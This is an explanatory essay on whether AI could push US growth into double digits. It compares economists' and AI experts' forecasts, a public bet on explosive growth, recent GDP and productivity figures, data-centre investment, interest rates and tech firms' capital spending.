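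The gas crisis is a good example of insiders overestimating how much an economy depends on their industry. But Germany coped because people found substitutes for gas more easily than industry had expected, and easy substitution would increase AI's effect on growth.

To see why, suppose an input accounts for 5 percent of spending. If the elasticity of substitution is near zero, losing half of the input cuts output by about half. If the elasticity is 0.5, output falls by only about 5 percent. If the input instead becomes free, and the workers and machines that produced it all move to other uses, output rises by about 5 percent with an elasticity near zero and by about 11 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. The German case therefore supports Moll's distrust of insiders but is also mild evidence against the weak-links argument for slow growth. Gas and human work are very different inputs, so the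 case is weak evidence for both conclusions.

### Do economists assume that AI stops improving?

Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, accepts that young technologists are too optimistic about AI's benefits, but thinks mainstream economists "suffer from tunnel vision of a different sort" and extrapolate from the AI they have already seen.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published forecasts and gives the assumptions behind most of them. In 12 of the 14, AI adds less than 3 percentage points a year to growth. The collection includes forecasts from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries) and the bank Goldman Sachs. The table shows some of these forecasts, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because some are for TFP and others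 for output per worker or GDP.

| Forecast | What AI adds to growth each year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | Firms automate 4.6% of all tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points | Firms eventually automate 23% of the tasks exposed to AI |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 points | AI saves 30% of the cost of a task |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | AI does no outdoor or physical work |
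| Korinek and Suh | Total growth of 18% | AI does every task within 20 years |

Moll and Imas cite Cunningham's collection to show that AI insiders often predict double-digit growth. The collection's November 2025 draft is weak evidence for that. Only two of its entries are in double digits, Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and the 30 percent from Epoch AI's GATE model, and both come from economic models, not company insiders. Cunningham also quotes GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, who does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

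The collection gives more support to the charge against economists. Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton group and an International Monetary Fund study all assume that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of exposed tasks, the old estimate based on image recognition. Aghion and Bunel's forecast starts from ratings of what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do with extra software. Penn Wharton assumes that the savings on each task will grow from about 25 to 40 percent over several decades, which is slow for AI. These forecasts all assume that AI won't learn to do nearly everything, so they can't show what would happen if it did.

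Other economists expect modest growth without making this assumption. According to Conversable Economist, Charles Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. Coey, a critic of such forecasts, also attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists mostly to weak links.

AI that could do every human job might still not bring fast growth if machine workers stayed expensive. But if machines became far cheaper than people at every kind of work, including physical work, growth could stay modest only if something else prevented firms from building or using them. Anyone who expects such machines but growth of only 2 or 3 percent would need to explain what that obstacle is.

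### What the experts forecast

Cunningham thinks that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues tested this with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who earned that title through unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

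Karger and colleagues looked for economists who had published on AI or growth, spoken at AI conferences or worked in leading departments. They also invited famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of these are in the final sample. The researchers chose company employees at random from the research and engineering staff of firms that develop or apply the most advanced models.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, finished the survey. It took eight hours on average, so people with an unusual interest in the subject may have been more likely to complete it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location, which changed the results little. They did not reweight the other groups' answers.

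Respondents first judged how capable AI would be by the end of 2030, using three scenarios:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can fit years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

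On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent.

Respondents also forecast average GDP growth over two five-year periods, first overall and then assuming each scenario. The table shows the median forecasts, with company employees and policy specialists combined as "AI experts".

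| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The study's abstract gives a median of 2.5 percent for every group, including the AI company employees. The employees' answer is very different from what their industry's leaders have suggested, but it comes from only 27 people.

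A forecast of 2.5 percent still implies that AI will raise growth. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison put growth at 1.9 to 2.1 percent in the same period. The economists expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by 1.2 percent a year before 2030, or 2.0 percent if AI progress is rapid. GDP growth of 10 percent would require TFP growth of about 5.7 percent a year.

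Economists most often explained their answers by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers had. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, lower immigration and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought very rapid progress could reduce output by causing mass departures from the workforce or social unrest.

Moll and Imas are much more optimistic. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth is higher than these economists' median forecast even for a world with rapid AI progress.

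### How likely do they think 10 percent is?

Medians don't show how much probability people put on extreme outcomes, so Karger and colleagues also asked for each person's 10th and 90th percentiles and combined the answers within each group. For 2025 to 2029, the economists' combined range is 0.7 to 4.6 percent growth overall, and 1.2 to 6.4 percent with rapid AI progress. For the late 2040s with rapid progress, the upper end of their range is 8.4 percent.

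The economists therefore put less than a 10 percent chance on double-digit growth in the late 2040s, even if AI progress is rapid. They give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, so that scenario adds at most about 1.4 percentage points to their overall probability of double-digit growth. The superforecasters think double-digit growth is more likely in the rapid scenario than the economists do, even before 2030. The AI experts' 90th percentile reaches 10 percent growth, the cap Karger and colleagues set on the combined figures, and some individual experts forecast much faster growth.

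The survey covered growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so it could not detect a boom like the one the leaders predict if it fell between those periods. Someone who expected 10 percent annual growth throughout the 2030s and then a return to 3.5 percent could have given the same answers as the median economist. The written explanations suggest that few economists had this in mind, but a level effect as large as the one in Anthropic's extreme scenario would appear as a temporary boom like this.

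Contrary to Cunningham, Karger and colleagues concluded that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and expects growth of 3.5 percent if it happens and 2.3 percent if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is about 2.5 percent. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent, her forecast rises only to 2.9 percent. If she leaves the chance at 14 percent but expects 10 percent growth in that scenario, her forecast rises to 3.4 percent.

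Cunningham may still be right about published forecasts. Acemoglu assumes that firms automate 4.6 percent of tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume that AI learns all of them. They differ more on capabilities and adoption than on economic theory. The survey respondents answered a different question, because they all considered the same three scenarios. Karger and colleagues also reminded them that regulation, social norms and practical problems could delay the use of capable AI, so respondents could still disagree widely about its economic effects.

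The answer also depends on how the question is asked. The public's direct growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4 percent a year. When Korinek and colleagues instead asked Americans about AI and calculated growth from their answers, the median for 2030 was 5.3 percent. The two surveys cover different people and periods, but the gap suggests that many people expect more from AI than their growth forecasts reflect, or that Anthropic's model predicts more growth from AI progress than they would.

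A more recent result from the Forecasting Research Institute also suggests caution. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that roughly four in five people in each group thought life at the end of 2030 would be much the same as in 2026. That wording is too vague to convert into a growth rate, because a country growing at 4 percent a year would probably still look much the same after four years.

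### Polls of prominent economists

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls two panels of leading economists, one in the United States and one in Europe. In *AI and Growth*, it asked both panels whether adopting AI would substantially increase growth, and they gave similar answers. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 poll in which most of the American panel agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much.

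Another poll, the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, asked about real income per person over two decades and whether AI would have a substantially bigger effect than the internet did. Acemoglu answered "uncertain" to the question about growth, as did Franklin Allen of Imperial College London, who is on the European panel.

These polls don't provide odds for double-digit growth, because their questions don't define "substantial." A rise in annual growth from 2 to 3 percent would be substantial by historical standards, so even a unanimous yes would be little evidence that economists expect 10 percent growth.

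### A bet on explosive growth

Moll has staked money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that five people agreed to on X in August 2026. William MacAskill, who with Moorhouse had argued that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade, staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho (not Anson Ho, who worked on GATE). In total, $60,000 is staked on explosive growth and $240,000 against it.

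The fast-growth side wins the bet if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The parties measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and the bet ends as soon as the official figures show a qualifying quarter. If the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will use the government's third estimate for that quarter.

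The bet's threshold of 15 percent growth in GDP per person is well above the 10 percent needed for double-digit growth. MacAskill and his allies would lose even if GDP per person grew by 14 percent a year for six years, which would more than double it. Growth of 10 percent a year or slightly more, which Amodei has called possible, would not be enough either. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by about 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, so they would narrowly win in 2030 unless the population grew by more than about 1.4 percent that year.

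The terms don't require AI to be the cause. Total GDP grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, so a similar wartime boom might also count.

Odds of 4 to 1 imply a probability of 20 percent, but nobody involved has to believe that number. The fast-growth side should accept the bet if it thinks the chance is higher than that, and the other side should accept if it thinks the chance is lower. If MacAskill believed the chance was 40 percent, he would expect to gain $10,000 on average. If Moll believed it was 2 percent, he would expect to gain $9,000. A few people negotiated these odds over two days, and Ho alone put up $200,000 of the $240,000 on his side.

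The 20 percent break-even probability may be biased, because money is probably worth less to people in a world that has suddenly become much richer. If a dollar in that world is worth half as much to the bettors, the break-even probability rises to 33 percent. This may not apply to MacAskill, because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity. Nobody has set the money aside, so the winners will also have to trust the losers to pay, possibly during a period of great upheaval.

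Still, the bet reveals more than an essay or an interview does, because it has a date, an official data series and a clear threshold, and whichever side is wrong loses money. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but calls the disagreement "genuine and important".

A win for the fast-growth side would also be much stronger evidence about which side is right than a loss would. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to two views, one that puts the chance of explosive growth by 2033 at 40 percent and one that puts it at 2 percent. If the growth happens, the observer should become 95 percent confident in the first view. If it doesn't, confidence in that view should fall only from 50 to 38 percent, because even its supporters thought explosive growth was less likely than not.

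Other estimates are for different events. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labor. This estimate is compatible with a much lower chance by 2033, because it covers another 67 years and assumes the necessary technology exists.

### Do track records settle it?

AI company leaders have recently been better at predicting AI than most outsiders. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, scored past forecasts in October and found that most forecasters had expected too little AI progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. This is a good reason to take seriously the leaders' predictions of what AI will be able to do in the next few years.

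Even if economists are wrong about the pace of AI, that is a weak reason to accept the company leaders' growth figures. If the rapid scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey were certain, the economists' own answers imply that their median growth forecast would rise from 2.5 to 3.3 percent for 2025–2029, and from 2.5 to 3.5 percent for the late 2040s. The AI experts' forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 3.0 to 5.3 percent. Both groups' forecasts would still be far below 10 percent.

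The economists could also be wrong about how the economy would respond to such capable AI, and nobody can check those forecasts until it exists. Their past accuracy on growth is little help in judging them, because American growth has stayed near 2 percent for about 150 years. Anyone who always predicted 2 percent would have an excellent long-run record but would miss a change in the trend.

The superforecasters' record has a similar limitation. Most of them qualified by ranking in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and forecasting geopolitical events is a different skill from predicting growth 20 years ahead.

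The leaders have no track record on this question yet either. The first of their growth forecasts to reach its deadline will be Musk's, in June 2027.

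## What do the economic data and financial markets show so far?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast, but less than half the 10 percent that would count as double-digit growth, and it followed a weak stretch. Growth was 2.1 percent in the first quarter, and Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports 0.2 percent for the last quarter of 2025. Over the four quarters, output rose by about 2.2 percent, almost the same as in 2025. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts average growth since 1947 at 3.1 percent.

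Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. It has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020, but the bureau's first estimate was 3.6 percent, so a single quarter's figure is not very reliable.

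Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations stands out in the release, with a rise of 5.0 percent over the year. These companies account for much of nonfarm output, so either productivity fell elsewhere or the two measures are inconsistent. If hours worked grow by 0.5 percent a year, double-digit GDP growth requires output per hour to rise by about 9.5 percent a year.

Musk's forecast of double-digit growth runs until 24 June 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. On the most generous reading, output has to rise by 2.4 percent in one quarter, which is an annual rate of 10 percent. Output rose by 1.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a running estimate for the fourth quarter of 2.9 percent at an annual rate, or about 0.7 percent for the quarter. If that is right, the economy would have to grow at an annual rate of almost 17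 percent in the first half of 2027 to be 10 percent larger in the second quarter than a year earlier.

### How much comes from building data centers?

GDP excludes imports, so when a company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract it as imports, leaving GDP unchanged. Estimates of AI's contribution therefore vary widely depending on whether they take imports into account. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* cites economist Jason Furman's calculation that technology investment made up 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. For the year to the second quarter of 2026, Knightley estimates that computers, software and data centers contributed 36 percent of growth after subtracting imports. With growth of around 2 percent, that is about 0.7 percentage points.

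Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve reach similar figures in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), but their estimates vary widely from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that they put the contribution at 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending added 0.75 points and imported equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14.

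Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. This leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic. Growth that quarter was the fastest of the AI boom so far, but most of it therefore came from other sources, such as consumer and government spending.

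Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) goes too far in the other direction by blaming imported AI equipment, in its headline, for lowering US growth by 1.5 points. The GDP calculation does subtract imports, but it also counts the same equipment in investment or inventories, so buying it didn't make the economy smaller. Some of the purchases may also have come early, because a 15 percent tariff on some of the goods was due to start on 4 December.

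None of these figures shows what growth would have been without AI. Data centers compete with other projects for workers and money. Knightley notes that business investment outside technology fell for six quarters in a row, and *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) describes companies that can't find construction workers. But rising technology share prices have made richer households more willing to spend. Knightley estimates that this adds about $144 billion a year to consumption, or 0.44 percent of GDP, assuming AI caused the whole rise in household financial wealth since ChatGPT's release.

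### How much comes from using AI?

No official statistic measures AI's contribution to economic growth. Soto and colleagues compare industries and find somewhat faster productivity growth in those most exposed to AI, such as finance and information. But the gap has been fairly steady over time, so it may have little to do with AI.

The best measure of how many firms use AI is a Census Bureau survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of firms in September 2023 said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and about 10 percent did by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, not just in producing goods and services, which immediately raised the figure. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that use under the new question rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025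 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure is 40.7 percent, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026).

At that pace, the share of firms using AI grows by about 50 percent a year. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI has to grow by about 140 percent a year. Firms that use AI would also have to increase their use by around 60 percent a year, which the survey's headline figures don't measure.

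Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, publishes an index of how many of its customers pay for AI. It records purchases instead of survey answers. But Ramp's customers are not representative of American firms, and the index misses free tools and AI built into other software.

Most use still seems to be light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly use AI, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

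These hours allow a rough estimate of the time AI saves. In Anthropic's model, AI currently makes the work people do with it 35 to 57 percent more productive, so someone who works with AI for 1.5 hours a week would save about 30 to 50 minutes. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. If each of them saved that much of a 40-hour week, they would save 0.5 to 0.8 percent of all American workers' time. If people spent the saved time producing something, GDP would get a one-time increase of about the same percentage.

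Anthropic's own formula gives an even smaller figure. With AI involved in 1.4 percent of all work, its total contribution to TFP by mid-2026 is between 0.25 and 0.4 percent. Rapid progress in AI has had so little effect on GDP mainly because people use AI for so little of their work.

Firms also need time and money to connect AI to their own systems. Even then, as Soto and colleagues note, speeding up one task may do little for a firm if the delay is elsewhere.

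### What GDP misses

A free chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP directly. Rubinton and Patro report that 55 percent of Americans used generative AI in August 2025, but bank data cited by Knightley suggest that only 2 to 3 percent of households pay for it.

Statisticians can also miss improvements in quality. For many services, they estimate output by dividing revenue by a price index. If an accounting firm uses AI to prepare the same number of tax returns at half the price, its revenue halves. Its measured output also halves if the price index doesn't reflect the discount.

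Other gains appear in the wrong year. Suppose a company spends $10 million training an AI model that it will use for several years. If statisticians count the spending as investment, it adds $10 million to GDP straight away, but if they count it as a current expense, it adds nothing until the model helps produce something for sale. The same applies to the time employees spend learning to use AI and reorganizing their work. When statisticians don't count these investments, measured productivity is too low while firms are making them and too high later, when firms benefit from them.

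These problems are real, but far too small to hide double-digit growth. Raising growth from 2 to 10 percent would take about $20,000 of extra output per household in the first year. If free AI were worth $1,000 a year to every household, its total value would be about 0.4 percent of GDP.

A company leader could still be right about AI progress but wrong about GDP, for instance if AI passed every test researchers set it while most firms used it for only an hour or two a week. GDP could also rise even if the leader were wrong about progress, because building data centers can add to GDP before anyone has found a good use for them.

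### What should interest rates do?

People who expect to be much richer save less, and firms that expect a boom borrow more to build. Both push up the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. In a common textbook case, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by one percentage point.

Bond yields suggest that investors are not certain AI will bring a long boom. If they were certain that growth would be 10 percent instead of 2 in ten of the next thirty years, the real yield on a thirty-year government bond would be about 2.5 percentage points higher than otherwise. That yield was 2.7 percent in May 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Without AI, it would then have been only about 0.2 percent, which is hard to believe.

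But if investors thought the boom had a 20 percent chance, the same calculation gives a rise of only about 0.4 points. The bond's payments matter most to its owner if the boom never comes, so that case influences its price most. A rise that small is easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates.

Wachter and Wachter find a similarly small effect in a fuller model, where growth eventually averages about 7 percent a year but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The rise is small because growth is so uncertain that people still want safe savings. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower the yield on American bonds by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points and hide most of the increase. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard double-digit growth as certain, but only weak evidence about whether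 they consider it possible.

Rates have in fact been rising. Baker reports that the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026, and that most observers attribute this mainly to AI spending. He isn't sure they are right, since investors may just expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rate higher. The yield also includes compensation for inflation, which Brown puts at 3.8 percent over the year to October.

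### What technology firms' investment implies

Wachter and Wachter also try to work out what companies must believe about AI to spend so much on it. They add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. It is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027.

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. It assumes that firms invest only if they expect to earn their required return, in which case the best amount of AI capital rises in proportion to the sector's productivity. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so spending of $155 billion in 2022 would be just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. Spending of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027 is enough to replace what wears out and raise the stock to about 2.7 times its original size. The firms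 are therefore investing as if AI had made the sector 2.7 times as productive.

This sector was only about 3 percent of the economy, so the jump raises GDP by 5 percent. To allow for further progress, Wachter and Wachter add a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. Growth has been ordinary so far, so the last column of the table shows the extra annual growth needed if the whole gain arrives between 2027 and 2030.

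| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's addition to GDP | AI sector's share of output | Extra growth per year, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | 1.3 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | 4.6 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | 12 points |

Only the singularity scenario brings double-digit growth. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller gain for it, about 40 percent.) Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances behind its 25 percent probability to represent maximum uncertainty, so that probability is not evidence from investment. The spending supports only the first jump and its 5 percent gain, which is still several times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate but far below 10 percent a year.

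Their long-run growth rate of 7 percent comes from the stock market. Investors in large American companies receive a dividend of about 1 percent a year. If they require a return of about 8 percent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. The result depends heavily on the required return, which includes an assumed 5 percentage points of compensation for risk. If that compensation is 3 points instead, expected growth falls below 5 percent.

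Some leaders expect more growth than even the singularity scenario projects. Wachter and Wachter cite a May 2026 interview in which Musk said the economy would probably double in five or six years, or grow 12 to 15 percent a year. They also interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year, which would require one more jump than their most extreme scenario includes.

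### Why markets may be wrong or hard to read

Managers can all be too optimistic at once, as telecom managers were when they laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. They may also overbuild even if they are right about the technology. If five companies each invest as though they will win most of the market, at least some will be disappointed. Managers could also invest too little, out of caution or to protect monopoly profits.

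Even wasteful investment can accompany real growth. Wachter and Wachter point out that American railroads grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and that owners later abandoned about 63 percent of the peak mileage. Yet income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910.

Share prices are an even less direct guide to GDP, because shareholders care about profits. If AI lets firms pay less in wages for the same output, profits rise but GDP doesn't. BLS puts workers' share of business output at 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since its records began in 1947, while nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent in a year. High share prices could therefore reflect a larger share of income for shareholders as well as faster growth. These companies also sell all over the world, so their profits are a poor guide to growth in any one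 country.

### What would move first?

If double-digit growth were coming, the amount of work people do with AI would probably rise well before GDP did. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI's share of all work reaches 7 percent by the start of 2028, about five times its mid-2026 level. Surveys of how many hours people use AI would detect such a rise better than surveys of whether firms use it at all.

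Productivity should then grow faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Soto and colleagues suggest comparing information, finance and professional services with construction, transport and hospitality. They also recommend watching job openings and layoffs in exposed industries, and unemployment among young workers, since firms may stop hiring beginners before they lay anyone off.

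The price of computing equipment matters too, because machine workers can be cheap only if the computers that run them are cheap. Computer prices had fallen for decades, but Baker reports that they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Soto and colleagues use South Korean export prices for memory chips as an early signal, because two Korean companies make about 70 percent of the world's supply of the most common type. Falling prices along with rising production would suggest that factories were catching up with demand.

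Investment would also have to spread far beyond a few companies. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) finds that all the growth in capital spending and research budgets among listed firms came from the largest companies with a positive view of AI. The five firms in Wachter and Wachter's study are spending about 2.4 percent of American GDP in 2026, whereas Anthropic's extreme scenario requires extra investment worth around half of GDP. In that scenario, AI adds 1.7 percentage points to TFP growth during 2027, so by early 2028 output per hour should be growing noticeably faster than its current 2.4 percent.
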